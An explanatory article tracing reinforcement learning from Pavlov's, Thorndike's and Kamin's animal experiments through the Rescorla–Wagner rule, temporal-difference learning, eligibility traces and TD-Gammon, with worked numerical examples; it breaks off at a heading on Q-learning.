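# From Animal Reward Learning to Q-Learning: Temporal-Difference Methods, Dopamine and the Debate over Reward-Driven Behaviour

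## What did research on animal learning discover about reward?

Reinforcement learning is learning from reward. In computer science, the term refers to methods in which a program tries actions, receives a number measuring how good each outcome is, and gradually favours the actions that produce the highest total over time. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the same term for the way animals and people learn from events such as food, money or pain. The two uses share a history. Psychologists worked out the first principles in experiments on dogs, cats and rats between the 1890s and the 1970s. In the 1980s, computer scientists turned those principles into algorithms, most notably temporal-difference learning, which improves each prediction of future reward by comparing it with the next prediction, and Q-learning, which learns how much reward each action will eventually bring. In the 1990s,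 neuroscientists found that the firing of certain brain cells that release dopamine closely resembled a quantity central to these algorithms. This history now figures in debates about addiction, whether machines trained on reward will come to seek it, and how to design the rewards that train them.

The animal experiments came in two forms. In classical (or Pavlovian) conditioning, one event signals another, and the second occurs regardless of what the animal does. In instrumental conditioning, the outcome depends on what the animal does. Niv (2009), in *Reinforcement learning in the brain*, treats classical conditioning as the model case of learning to predict and instrumental conditioning as that of learning to choose.

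### Learning to predict: Pavlov's dogs

In *Conditioned Reflexes*, the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov (1927) measured dogs' prediction of food by counting drops of saliva. A small operation brought the opening of a dog's salivary duct out through the skin so that he could collect the drops. Food placed in the dog's mouth started the flow within one or two seconds. Pavlov called this inborn response an unconditioned reflex. He then played a metronome that the dog had learned to associate with feeding. With no food in sight, saliva began to flow after nine seconds, and eleven drops fell in 45 seconds. The dog also turned towards the place where food usually appeared and licked its lips. Pavlov called this acquired response a conditioned reflex.

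Even the sight of food turned out to be a learned signal. A colleague, Zitovich, raised puppies on nothing but milk and then showed them bread and meat. The puppies did not salivate at the sight or smell of these foods until they had eaten them several times.

### Learning to choose: Thorndike's cats

Pavlov fed his dogs whether or not they salivated, but the American psychologist Edward Thorndike (1911), in *Animal intelligence*, made food depend on what the animal did. He shut hungry cats in wooden boxes with food outside. In the simplest box, a wire loop hung six inches above the floor, and pulling it released the door. A cat new to the box would claw, bite and squeeze at everything within reach until it happened to catch the loop. One animal, cat 12, took 160 seconds to get out the first time, then 30, 90 and 60. On the last four of its 24 trials, it took 8, 6, 6 and 7 seconds. The jump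 from 30 to 90 was probably luck, since early successes are accidents, but overall the times fell gradually. Thorndike thought the pleasure of escape and food slowly "stamped in" the successful movement while the useless ones died away.

Another box had no mechanism for the cat to work. Thorndike let the cat out whenever it licked itself, and before long cats began licking as soon as he put them in. Licking has no sensible connection with opening a door, but the reward strengthened it because the reward came just after the licking.

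Thorndike drew the *law of effect* from such experiments. When an animal makes several responses in the same situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely when it recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. So that the law would not depend on guesses about feelings, he defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. A state can meet this definition without being good for the animal, and Thorndike listed overeating and drunkenness among the strongest satisfiers of human beings.

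Thorndike argued that an action's outcome must affect learning, while some of his contemporaries thought repetition alone could explain it. He considered a cat that naturally tries some useless movement many times for each time it tries the one that opens the door. If only practice mattered, the useless movement would gain a larger lead with every trial, and the cat would get worse at escaping. In fact, cats get better.

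Four of the five cats that Thorndike tested failed to escape from a box whose loop hung outside the bars and had to be pulled in just the right direction, and five of eight failed to escape from a box with a thumb latch. Reward cannot strengthen an action that the animal never performs, and every later trial-and-error method has the same limit. *Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2019), a retrospective by one of the computer scientists who founded the modern field, notes that psychologists still dispute the law of effect and have amended it, partly because punishment does not work as the opposite of reward. But they widely accept it as a basic principle behind much behaviour.

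### Why pairing is not enough: Kamin's blocking experiment

The traditional account of classical conditioning held that an animal will connect a cue with an outcome if the two occur together often enough. In the late 1960s, several laboratories found cases where this did not happen. Leon Kamin, who worked at McMaster University in Canada, reported the best known of these in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (1967).

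Kamin used an electric shock as the outcome instead of food. His rats first learned to press a bar for food pellets. While they pressed, he turned on a noise, a light, or both for three minutes, then immediately gave a half-second shock. A rat that expects a shock stops pressing, so he used the drop in pressing to measure how strongly the rat expected one. He divided the number of presses during the cue by the total number during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means that the cue had no effect, and a ratio near zero means that the rat almost completely stopped pressing. After training, he tested different groups with the light alone.

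| Training with shock | Median ratio when tested with the light |
| --- | --- |
| 8 trials of noise and light together | 0.05 |
| 16 trials of noise, then 8 of noise and light together | 0.45 |
| 24 trials of noise only | 0.44 |
| 8 trials of noise and light together, then 16 of noise | 0.25 |

Rats that met the noise and light together from the start feared the light intensely (0.05). Rats that already knew the noise meant shock reacted to the light (0.45) about as little as rats that had never seen it paired with anything. Both groups had seen the light followed by shock eight times, but in the second group, learning about the noise had *blocked* learning about the light. The last group had the same trials as the blocked group in the opposite order and still showed a fair amount of fear, so the number of shocks cannot explain the result.

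The rats did notice the light, although Kamin first suspected that they were too absorbed by the noise. When he first added the light, the median ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15 before any shock could make a difference, and 106 of 153 rats changed in that direction. But the noise already predicted the shock perfectly, so the light added no information. Kamin proposed that an animal learns about a cue only when the outcome "surprises" it. To test this, he made the outcome surprising again by raising the shock from 1 to 4 milliamps when he added the light. The light's ratio fell to 0.14, which means that the rats had learned about it. A strong shock was not enough by itself, because when the shock was 4 milliamps from the beginning, the ratio was 0.36 and the noise still largely blocked learning about the light.

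The effect is robust. Kamin's companion report, *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, describes a programme that had used more than 1,000 rats. Light blocked noise just as noise blocked light. Tripling the number of combined trials to 24 did not prevent blocking, but cutting the first stage to four noise trials made it only partial, with a ratio of 0.26. However, a more sensitive test showed that blocked rats had learned a little about the light, and that they learned as much from one combined trial as from eight. This is roughly what one would expect if the shock was still somewhat surprising the first time the light appeared, but not afterwards. Kamin's colleague H. M. Jenkins got very similar results using reward, with pigeons working for food, and Seriès, in *Reinforcement Learning in the Brain (Overview)*, notes that blocking also occurs in people.

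### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Two psychologists at Yale turned surprise into arithmetic. Robert Rescorla had already argued that what counts is whether a cue changes the odds of the outcome. If shocks come just as often without the cue as with it, an animal can experience many pairings and learn little. According to Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, he and Allan Wagner presented their theory in May 1969 at a McMaster conference, with Kamin among the participants. The published version is Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*. In Niv's notation, each cue present on a trial changes as follows:

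new V(i) = old V(i) + η × (λ − ΣV)

- V(i) is the associative strength of cue i, that is, how strongly the animal expects the outcome because of that cue.
- ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present on the trial, and so the animal's total prediction.
- λ (lambda) is the strength that the outcome can support. A bigger reward has a bigger λ, and when no reward comes λ is zero.
- η (eta) is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one trial moves the strength. It can depend on how noticeable the cue and the outcome are.

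The term in brackets measures surprise, the difference between what happened and what all the cues together led the animal to expect. Later writers call it a reward prediction error. In one example, a tone always comes before food, the learning rate is 0.5 and the reward is 1.

| Trial | Prediction before | Error | Change (half the error) | Strength after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
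| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

Each trial closes half the remaining gap, so learning is fast at first and then levels off. After ten trials, the tone's prediction is about 0.999. If the experimenter then adds a light and keeps giving the same food, the light starts at zero, so the total prediction is still about 0.999 and the error is about 0.001. The light and the tone each gain half of that, 0.0005, which removes the error, and the light stays at 0.0005 however long training continues. If the animal had met the tone and light together from the start, the first error would have been 1 and the light would have reached 0.5, a thousand times as much.

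The model also reproduces the results of Kamin's variations. If the first stage stops after one trial, with the tone at 0.5, the light gains 0.25, so blocking is partial. If the reward doubles when the light appears, the error rises back to about 1 and the light gains about 0.5.

The same arithmetic also predicts a less obvious effect, called over-expectation. If a tone and a light are trained separately until each has a value of 1, and are then presented together with the usual single reward, the prediction is 2, the reward is 1, and the error is −1. Both cues should therefore drop to 0.5, even though the animal has received food every time. The effect was unknown when the theory implied it, and experiments confirmed it, which is strong evidence for a one-line rule with two free parameters.

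Rescorla and Wagner could also account for the finding about odds by counting the experimental chamber itself as a cue. If shocks come at random, the chamber soon predicts them and blocks learning about other cues. Gallistel (2021), in *Robert Rescorla*, thinks this explanation was a mistake. In Gallistel's view, the early experiments had shown that animals learn how much information one event gives about the timing of another, and the 1972 model ignored that. Rescorla himself later described conditioning as learning the relations among events, through which an animal represents its environment. He rejected the textbook picture in which one stimulus comes to trigger another's reflex. The rule has other known failures, but Siegel and Allan quote with approval a judgement that its successors are much more complicated and fail at least as often.

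The rule has the same mathematical form as the "delta rule", a method for training simple artificial neural networks that the engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960. Psychologists and engineers had independently arrived at the same way of learning from mistakes, a coincidence that mattered a great deal for later work.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule ignores timing within a trial, so it makes the same prediction whether the tone comes before, during or after the food. In real animals, this timing makes a large difference to learning. Pavlov reported an experiment in which the passage of time itself became a cue. A dog got food every thirty minutes, and when the experimenter skipped a feeding, the dog still salivated at about the thirtieth minute. It showed no sign of expecting food in between.

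The rule also makes the wrong prediction for chains of cues. One of Pavlov's co-workers, Frolov, showed a dog a black square for ten seconds, waited fifteen seconds, and then sounded a metronome that the dog already associated with food. No food followed. By the tenth showing, the square drew five and a half drops of saliva in 25 seconds, having drawn none before. This is second-order conditioning, in which a cue gains power by predicting another cue. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the opposite should happen. With the metronome's value at 1 and no food, the error is −1, so the square's value should fall to −0.5 and the square should become a signal that food is *not* coming. Timing also matters, as Pavlov found that the square had to disappear some seconds before the metronome began and that a shorter gap gave a quite different result. Niv stresses how common such chains are outside the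 laboratory. Money, for example, is appealing only because of what it leads to.

Finally, the rule covers only prediction. It describes how a dog learns to expect food, but not how a cat learns to pull a loop. Thorndike's law covers the cat's learning but doesn't include expectations. A theory that combined the two would need a more exact way to describe situations, choices and delayed rewards.

### States, actions, policies and values

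That language came from mathematics and engineering. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) illustrates it with a learner pictured as a bird looking for food. The bird wakes in a hedge. It can fly to the lawn, find one worm at once, and stop foraging for the morning. Or it can fly to the wood, where there is nothing to eat at first, search the undergrowth, and find a bush with berries worth two worms.

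The hedge, the wood and the bush are *states*, the situations the bird can be in. Flying to the lawn, flying to the wood, searching and eating are *actions*. The *reward* is a number for how good the immediate outcome is: 1 for the worm, 2 for the berries, and 0 for the flight to the wood and for the search. A *policy* is the bird's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "from the hedge, always go to the wood". A policy can also involve chance, such as going to the wood on half of all mornings.

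To compare the two trips one has to add up rewards that arrive at different times. The *discounted return* does this by counting each reward for less the later it comes:

return = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the lawn brings a return of 1 and the wood brings 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, so the wood is better. With γ at 0.5, the berries count for only a quarter of their value, so the wood brings 0.5 and the lawn is better. Jensen gives three interpretations of γ. The learner may actually care less about distant rewards. There may be a fixed chance at every step that the opportunity ends, for example because a hawk appears. Or discounting may just be a technical device that makes learning less noisy.

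The *value* of a state is the average return a learner can expect if it starts there and follows a given policy. If the bird always goes for the berries and γ is 0.9, the bush has a value of 2, the wood 1.8 and the hedge 1.62. The wood is worth nearly as much as the bush, even though the bird gets no immediate reward there, because value is a forecast of the reward to come. If the search succeeds only half the time and the bird otherwise goes hungry, the value of the wood drops to 0.9 and that of the hedge to 0.81, and the bird would do better on the lawn.

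A task described in this way is a *Markov decision process* if the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The bird's morning would break this condition if the bush were bare whenever the bird had fed there the day before. Treating "bush with berries" and "bare bush" as two different states would fix this by including the missing fact in the state.

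### Credit assignment, and the difference between a critic and a teacher

The bird gets its berries because of the choice it made in the hedge, two steps before eating, but that choice brought no reward at the time. To learn from the berries, the bird has to work out which of its actions deserves the credit. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky named this the *credit-assignment problem* in 1961. It arises whenever a reward comes late and depends on a series of actions, as in a board game, where forty moves may lead to a single win or loss.

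The law of effect deals badly with delayed reward, because it strengthens what satisfaction *closely* follows. Thorndike saw this difficulty in his own data. He suggested that when the first few successes come five minutes apart, the effect of one may almost wear off before the next. He also built a box that opened only after three separate acts, and two of five cats never mastered it. If the bird already knows that the wood is worth 1.8, it can learn that leaving the hedge for the wood was a good move without waiting for the berries, but it has to learn such values first.

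A reward is also an *evaluation* rather than a *correction*. It measures how good an outcome was without showing what the learner should have done. Barto says this surprised him and his colleagues when they looked into the early history of machine learning. Most machine learning has relied on corrections: the program labels a photograph "cat", the answer sheet has "dog", and the program adjusts itself to reduce the mismatch. Barto compares reward to a film critic's score. A critic can give a film a low score without any idea of what a better one would look like, and could even base the score on an audience's reaction without having watched the film.

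A bird that gets a reward of 1 on the lawn cannot tell whether 1 is good until it tries the wood. Learning from evaluation therefore requires trying different actions, much as natural selection requires variation, while a learner that is given the correct answers can improve without experimenting. Barto found that early researchers often confused the two kinds of learning. Widrow and Hoff, for instance, described their error-correcting method as "trial and error". Research on real trial-and-error learning largely stopped for years, partly because people believed they were already doing it.

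Prediction doesn't have this problem. If the bird expects two worms' worth of berries and finds only one, the right answer was one, and a rule like Rescorla–Wagner can use that directly to correct the prediction. But when the bird chooses between lawn and wood, it finds out only how much food it got, not which choice was right.

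## How did temporal-difference learning grow out of that research?

Temporal-difference learning came out of a project at the University of Massachusetts in the late 1970s. The researchers set out to study learning by trial and error, and found that a program could learn this way much better if it also learned to predict. By then, the idea of a machine that learns from reward was about thirty years old.

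### Trial and error in early AI

The British mathematician Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system" in a 1948 report. Whenever the machine had no fixed action for its present configuration, it would choose one at random and record the choice tentatively. A pain signal would cancel all the tentative records, and a pleasure signal would make them permanent. This resembles Thorndike's law of effect, but it assigns credit crudely, since one pleasure signal would confirm every recent choice, including those that had not helped.

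Turing did little to develop the design, according to Barto. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described an electromechanical mouse called Theseus that used a kind of trial and error to find its way through a maze. In 1954 Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated reward learning in a network of neuron-like units on a digital computer, and Minsky described a similar analog machine in his doctoral thesis.

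Research on trial-and-error learning then nearly stopped. Farley and Clark's next paper dealt only with recognising patterns, a task where a teacher can supply the right answers, and the best-known neural networks of the following years also learned from a teacher's corrections. Confusion between the two kinds of learning contributed to this, and Barto notes that most AI researchers also turned from learning to symbolic reasoning and saw trial and error as a typical "weak method", a general-purpose technique without much power.

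The main exception was a checkers program that Arthur Samuel described in 1959. It scored each board position with a formula that weighed features of the position. To choose a move, it looked several moves ahead and worked back from the scores of the positions it reached, assuming that each side would play as well as it could. This gave a "backed-up" score for the current position. The program then adjusted the formula so that its direct score for one position came closer to the backed-up score for the next. It could therefore learn about each position from the one that followed, without waiting for the end of the game.

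Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, explains that nothing in Samuel's method tied the scores to who actually won. A formula that gave every position the same score would make successive scores agree perfectly but would be useless for playing. Samuel tried to prevent this with a fixed term for having more pieces than the opponent, but the adjustable terms could cancel it out. The program did get worse during long runs of play against itself, and Samuel found that setting its largest weight to zero got it improving again. He thought this had jolted it out of a local optimum, but Sutton suggests that the formula had drifted towards scores that changed little from move to move and had little to do with winning. Sutton wrote that the program came to rival checkers masters, while according to Barto's later account it beat Samuel but not expert players.

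### Klopf's pleasure-seeking neurons

In 1972 A. Harry Klopf, a physiologist who worked for the US Air Force, proposed that single neurons are hedonists, each working to maximize a local equivalent of pleasure and minimize a local equivalent of pain. Most researchers at the time treated a neuron as a logic gate that combines its inputs into an output. In his theory, which applies the law of effect to a single cell, the connections that made a neuron fire grow stronger if "pleasure" follows and weaken if "pain" follows.

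Klopf's idea brought Barto and Sutton together, as they explained in *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a Communications of the ACM interview after they won the 2024 Turing Award. Klopf disagreed with the prevailing view that living systems mainly try to keep their internal conditions constant, and thought that intelligence was about maximising something. He was also disappointed that machine learning had given up on agents that learn and had become pattern recognition, so he got the Air Force to fund a project at the University of Massachusetts to find out whether his hypothesis was new and worth pursuing.

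Barto joined the project as a postdoctoral researcher in 1977, and has since called the hypothesis "a kind of a crazy idea". Sutton, a psychology student at Stanford, found Klopf's work in the library and wrote to him. After they met, Klopf suggested that Sutton apply to Massachusetts for graduate school. Sutton arrived about a year after the project began and became Barto's first doctoral student. The professors in charge left the two alone for five years, and they spent the time reading through early machine learning and the psychology of animal learning. They concluded that Klopf's idea deserved more work.

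Whether neurons are hedonists, as Klopf proposed, is still unsettled, but temporal-difference learning doesn't depend on the answer. Barto points to a 2018 experiment in which Athalye and colleagues recorded from groups of neurons in mice and triggered dopamine neurons whenever a group produced a chosen pattern of activity. The pattern became more frequent, as Klopf would have expected, but Barto accepts that other explanations are possible.

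### The actor and the critic

A learner that relies on the law of effect has trouble when reward comes late. Barto says in the interview that the solution drew on a principle from animal learning, that predictors of reward act as rewards. Pavlov's dogs, for example, came to salivate at a black square that was followed only by a metronome they already associated with food. If a program could learn which situations predict reward, moving into a situation that predicts more of it could serve as an immediate reward for the action that led there.

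Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, used this principle to balance a pole hinged to a cart. The program could only push the cart. It received the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle was changing. Its only feedback was a penalty when an attempt failed, for example because the pole fell too far. The push that caused a fall may have come well before it, so blaming the last push would often be wrong.

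The program had an *actor* that chose the pushes and a *critic* that predicted the penalty to come. At each moment, it took the following steps.

1. The actor reads the present state and pushes the cart. It starts with no preference between pushes, and chance plays a part in its choices so that it tries different ones.
2. The cart and pole move into a new state, and the program receives the penalty if the pole has fallen.
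3. The critic adds any penalty just received to its prediction for the new state, and subtracts its prediction for the old state.
4. The result goes to both parts. The critic uses it to correct its prediction for the old state. The actor makes the same push more likely in that state if the result is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a fall counts as −1 and the critic's prediction is −0.6 when the pole leans left. The actor pushes the cart left, which brings it back under the pole, and the prediction for the new state is −0.2. Ignoring discounting, the temporal-difference error is −0.2 − (−0.6) = 0.4. The actor becomes more likely to push left when the pole leans left, and the critic raises its prediction for that state. The program learns this from a single push, before any penalty arrives, even though the next fall may be far away.

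The 0.4 corrects the critic's prediction, because later events have provided a better estimate of what that prediction should have been. But it only evaluates the actor's action, so the actor still has to experiment.

The critic also becomes more useful as the program improves. The program drops the pole less often, so it would learn less and less from the penalty alone, but the critic gives it feedback at every step.

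The actor and the critic were each a single neuron-like element, which links them to Klopf's work. Barto and colleagues argued that an element inside a larger network faces a learning problem at least as hard as balancing the pole. A neuron deep in a brain is in much the same position as the actor, because its firing affects what happens to the animal only through a long chain of other events.

### The temporal-difference error

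The critic's calculation follows from a property that all correct values share. The return from the present moment consists of the first reward plus a discounted copy of the return from the next moment:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + …)

A state's value is the average return from that state, so correct values satisfy

V(now) = the average of r + γV(next)

Jensen's foraging bird gives an example: with a discount factor of 0.9, the wood's value of 1.8 is 0.9 times the bush's value of 2. While the bird is still learning, its estimates will not fit together like this. The mismatch is the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error, usually written δ (delta):

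δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

To learn, the bird moves its old estimate some of the way towards the new one:

new V(now) = old V(now) + ηδ

If the bird values the wood at 1 and then finds the bush, which it values at 2, the error is 0 + 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.5, the wood's value rises to 1.4 before the bird has eaten anything.

When nothing of value follows the reward, V(next) is zero and the error is r − V(now), the Rescorla–Wagner error for a single cue. Temporal-difference learning adds the next prediction to that error. Sutton credits Ian Witten with proposing an error of this kind for discounted sums earlier, in 1977. Witten sketched a proof that it would work, but Sutton thought the theorem was probably false. John Holland's "bucket brigade", a method for training programs made of competing rules, also passes credit back from each step to the one before.

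Sutton illustrates how temporal-difference (TD) learning differs from conventional learning with a weather forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. On Monday the forecast is a 50% chance of rain, and on Tuesday it is 75%. A conventional learner waits until Saturday and then compares every forecast with the weather. A TD learner raises its forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast comes in.

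In a longer example, a learner passes through three states, A, B and C, and receives a reward of 1 on leaving C. All values start at zero, the learning rate is 0.5, and there is no discounting.

| Trial | Error at A | Error at B | Error at C | Values of A, B and C afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125, 0.5, 0.875 |

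On the first trial, the learner moves from A to B and from B to C without any error, because it predicts no reward and receives none. The reward after C is unexpected, so C's value rises by 0.5. On the second trial, B gains half of C's 0.5 because it leads to a state that now has value. On the third trial, A begins to gain from B in the same way. The prediction of reward thus moves backwards through the chain, although the reward itself still arrives at the end. The largest error also moves back, and by the fifth trial it is at A (0.375, against 0.25 at B and about 0.06 at C). With enough trials, all three values approach 1 and the errors disappear.

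Sutton calls learning from one's own earlier predictions "bootstrapping", and he uses a board game to show why it can be better than waiting for the outcome. A player knows from long experience that a certain position loses nine times in ten. One day the player reaches an unfamiliar position, moves from there into the bad one, and then wins anyway. A method that learns from outcomes will rate the unfamiliar position as a winning one, because the only game that included it was won. A TD method will rate it as poor because it led to a poor position. The TD rating is better, since the win came from luck later in the game.

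The argument depends on the bad position being equally bad however the player reached it. Sutton describes an unusual case in which players usually lose from that position but always win if they reached it from the unfamiliar one. A TD method may then do worse than one that learns from outcomes. The case violates the Markov condition, and Sutton concedes that such problems are harder for TD methods than for conventional ones.

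### Eligibility traces

In the three-state example, A's value did not change until the third trial. In a chain of a hundred states, the first state's value would not change until the hundredth trial. A learner that waited for the reward and then moved every state's value halfway towards it would have set them all to 0.5 after one trial.

An *eligibility trace*, a temporary record of how recently the learner visited a state, allows something in between. The trace goes up by 1 at each visit and then fades, and every error changes each state's value in proportion to its trace. How fast the trace fades depends on λ, a number between 0 and 1 that is unrelated to the λ in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. With λ at 0.5, the trace halves at each step. When the learner leaves C on the first trial, C has a trace of 1, B has 0.5 and A has 0.25, so the error of 1 changes the values of all three.

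| λ | A after one trial | B after one trial | C after one trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Sutton named the whole family TD(λ). TD(0) is the plain method of the previous example, which changes only the latest state. TD(1) is at the other end, and Sutton proved that it makes exactly the same total changes over a sequence as Widrow and Hoff's delta rule, which compares every prediction with the final outcome. The proof uses the fact that the errors along the way add up to the final error. On the third trial above, the errors of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 add up to 1, which is the reward of 1 minus A's old prediction of 0. This works for any sequence of predictions because the intermediate ones cancel in the sum.

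Even TD(1) has a practical advantage over the delta rule, which has to store a whole sequence and do all its calculations at the end. TD(1) can do some of the calculation at each step and keep only a running trace, so for sequences of up to a hundred steps it often needs about a hundredth of the memory. With λ below 1, the method also makes different changes from the delta rule, and Sutton wanted to know whether they were better.

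### Sutton's random walk

He tested this on a problem so simple that he could calculate the right answers. It has seven positions in a row, labelled A to G. A walk starts at D, in the middle, moves left or right with equal chance at each step, and stops when it reaches A or G. The learner has to predict how likely the walk is to end at G from each of the five inner positions. The correct probabilities for B to F are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6.

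Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and trained seven versions of TD(λ) on the same sets, with λ at 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. He measured how far each version's predictions typically were from the correct probabilities (the root-mean-square error) and averaged the result over the 100 sets.

In one experiment, each version went through its ten walks repeatedly until its predictions settled. TD(0) did best and TD(1), the delta rule, did worst. The original article's graph, with a scale from 0.10 to 0.20, was wrong, and the journal later printed an *Erratum* with a new graph on which the errors lie between about 0.19 and 0.25. The faulty graph's axis label referred to the best learning rate, which mattered only in Sutton's other experiment, so the journal had probably printed that experiment's graph twice. The new graph shows larger errors for every method, but their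 order is still as Sutton described it. The standard error was about 0.01, so the gap between TD(0) and TD(1) is too large to be chance.

The result looks paradoxical because mathematicians had already proved that the delta rule gives the smallest possible error on the walks it learns from. But ten walks contain a good deal of chance variation, and the delta rule fits that too. Sutton proved that TD(0) instead converges to the predictions that would be exactly right if the observed frequencies of moving from each state to the next were the true probabilities.

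Suppose that in the board game the player has reached the bad position ten times, losing nine games and winning one, and that only the winning game passed through the unfamiliar position. The delta rule gives the unfamiliar position a value of 1, which fits its single game perfectly. TD(0) gives it 0.1, because it has always led to the bad position, from which the player has won one game in ten. A program could calculate such estimates directly by keeping a table of how often each state follows each other state. For a thousand states, the table would have a million entries, while TD(0) needs only about a thousand numbers.

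In the other experiment, Sutton trained each version on its ten walks only once, starting with every prediction at 0.5, and tried a range of learning rates. TD(1) was again the worst, at every learning rate, and the best λ was about 0.3. TD(0) learned slowly, as it had in the three-state chain. If the first walk goes from D through E and F to G, TD(0) changes only its prediction for F. That change needs repeated passes through the data to spread fully to the earlier states.

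Sutton also gave the first valid proof that a TD method learns correct predictions. The proof covers TD(0) on tasks where the next state depends only on the present one and every sequence eventually ends. On these tasks, the predictions become correct on average if the learning rate is small enough and the learner's information distinguishes the states well enough. Sutton conjectured that the same is true for the cases between TD(0) and TD(1), and Peter Dayan proved this in 1992.

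Sutton acknowledged that he had not proved that TD methods learn faster in general. The random walk also suits them unusually well, because it satisfies the Markov condition exactly and its states are fully observable.

### Explaining conditioning in real time

Sutton and Barto also used these ideas to explain the animal experiments that had inspired them. In 1981 they published a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule that worked from moment to moment instead of trial by trial. It failed when the cue and the outcome came close together, because in the model the cue could then become a signal that the outcome was *not* coming. In 1987 they replaced it with a model based on the TD error, and they described the new model more fully in 1990.

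The TD model divides each trial into short steps. As in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the animal's prediction is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, so the model still explains blocking. Every cue has an eligibility trace, which builds up while the cue lasts and fades afterwards.

Balkenius and Morén (1998), in *Computational Models of Classical Conditioning*, independently tested the temporal-difference model against four others, including one of Balkenius's own. They used Sutton's code and got the same results as the 1990 publication. The model accounts for several findings about timing that the Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot address.

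When experimenters train a rabbit to close its eyelid at a signal, learning is best if the signal comes about a quarter of a second before the event it predicts. Learning gets weaker as the interval grows, and there should be none when the signal comes too late. The TD model produces a curve of roughly this shape because a signal that comes after the event has no trace when the event occurs, and one that came long before has only a faint trace. This curve follows from the learning rule, whereas Klopf chose a set of constants in his rival model to match the animal data.

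The TD model also handles chains of cues, such as Frolov's black square and metronome, which the Rescorla–Wagner rule gets wrong. If the metronome has a value of 1 and the square has none, the error when the square gives way to the metronome is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the square's value rises. When the metronome then ends without food, the error is negative and mainly lowers the metronome's value. The square's new value should therefore fade unless the experimenter maintains the metronome's value by pairing it with food, and second-order conditioning in animals is indeed usually weak.

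In a related finding, animals learn little about a cue that comes too long before food, but they learn much more about it if the experimenter fills the gap with another cue. The middle cue acts like state B in the three-state chain, gaining value from what follows and passing it back to the early cue.

The model predicts an exception to blocking. If an animal already knows that a tone means food, and a new light comes on before the tone rather than with it, the animal should learn about the light too, because only the light could have predicted the tone. Sutton cites a rabbit experiment by Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham (1987) as part of the evidence that animals may use a TD method. The paper's title, "Temporal primacy overrides prior training", summarizes the result.

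The model also misses some well-known facts. An animal that has learned an association and then lost it, because the cue kept coming without the outcome, relearns it faster than it learned it the first time. In the TD model, losing the association brings the cue's strength back towards zero and leaves no record of the earlier learning, so relearning takes just as long. If the animal rests after losing the association, the response often returns by itself, but nothing in the model changes during a rest. In some experiments, learning starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, but the model does not show the slow start. Balkenius and Morén also found that the model produces second-order conditioning only for some lengths of cue. They hesitate to count this as a failure, because experimenters have often had trouble reproducing the effect in animals.

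The TD model has the same problems with relearning and rest as the Rescorla–Wagner rule, so it is an improvement on that rule rather than a complete theory. Balkenius and Morén tested five models and found that none could explain everything. They complain about the common opinion that conditioning is simple and was explained long ago.

### TD-Gammon

The first major success of TD learning came in the early 1990s with TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro of IBM. A neural network took in a position and estimated how the game would end. The program played both sides, preferring moves that led to positions it rated highly. After each move, it used the TD error to shift its rating of the earlier position towards its rating of the later one. At the end of the game, it used the actual result in place of the later rating. This firmly tied the ratings to winning, which Samuel's program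 had failed to do.

TD-Gammon had to solve the credit-assignment problem in two senses. It used the TD error to determine how to revise its rating of each position in a game, and *backpropagation*, the standard method for training networks with several layers, to determine which of the network's many connections to change to make that revision. Sutton had pointed out in 1988 that the two methods were compatible, and Anderson had already combined them on smaller problems.

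Tesauro gave the program little knowledge of backgammon. It still learned to play nearly as well as the world's best players, though some versions were stronger than others. Barto recalls that its success surprised him and many others in the field.

He was also surprised by how little computing it took. Reinforcement learning had a deserved reputation for being slow, and TD-Gammon needed more than a million games. But backgammon, as Tesauro represented it, has about 10²⁰ positions. Dynamic programming, the standard way to calculate an optimal strategy, has to go through all of them many times, and Barto and his colleagues estimated that a single pass would have taken the fastest computers of the day more than 1,000 years. TD-Gammon trained on positions that came up in play and used its network to evaluate similar ones. TheTD-Gammon strategy only approximated the best one, and it was shaped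 by playing against itself.

DeepMind's Go programs of 2016 and 2017 later combined reinforcement learning with much larger networks and a search through possible moves. Like them, TD-Gammon had the rules of its game built in. It learned the values of positions rather than moves, so to choose a move it needed the rules to work out which position each one would produce.

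## How did Q-learning arise, and how does it work?

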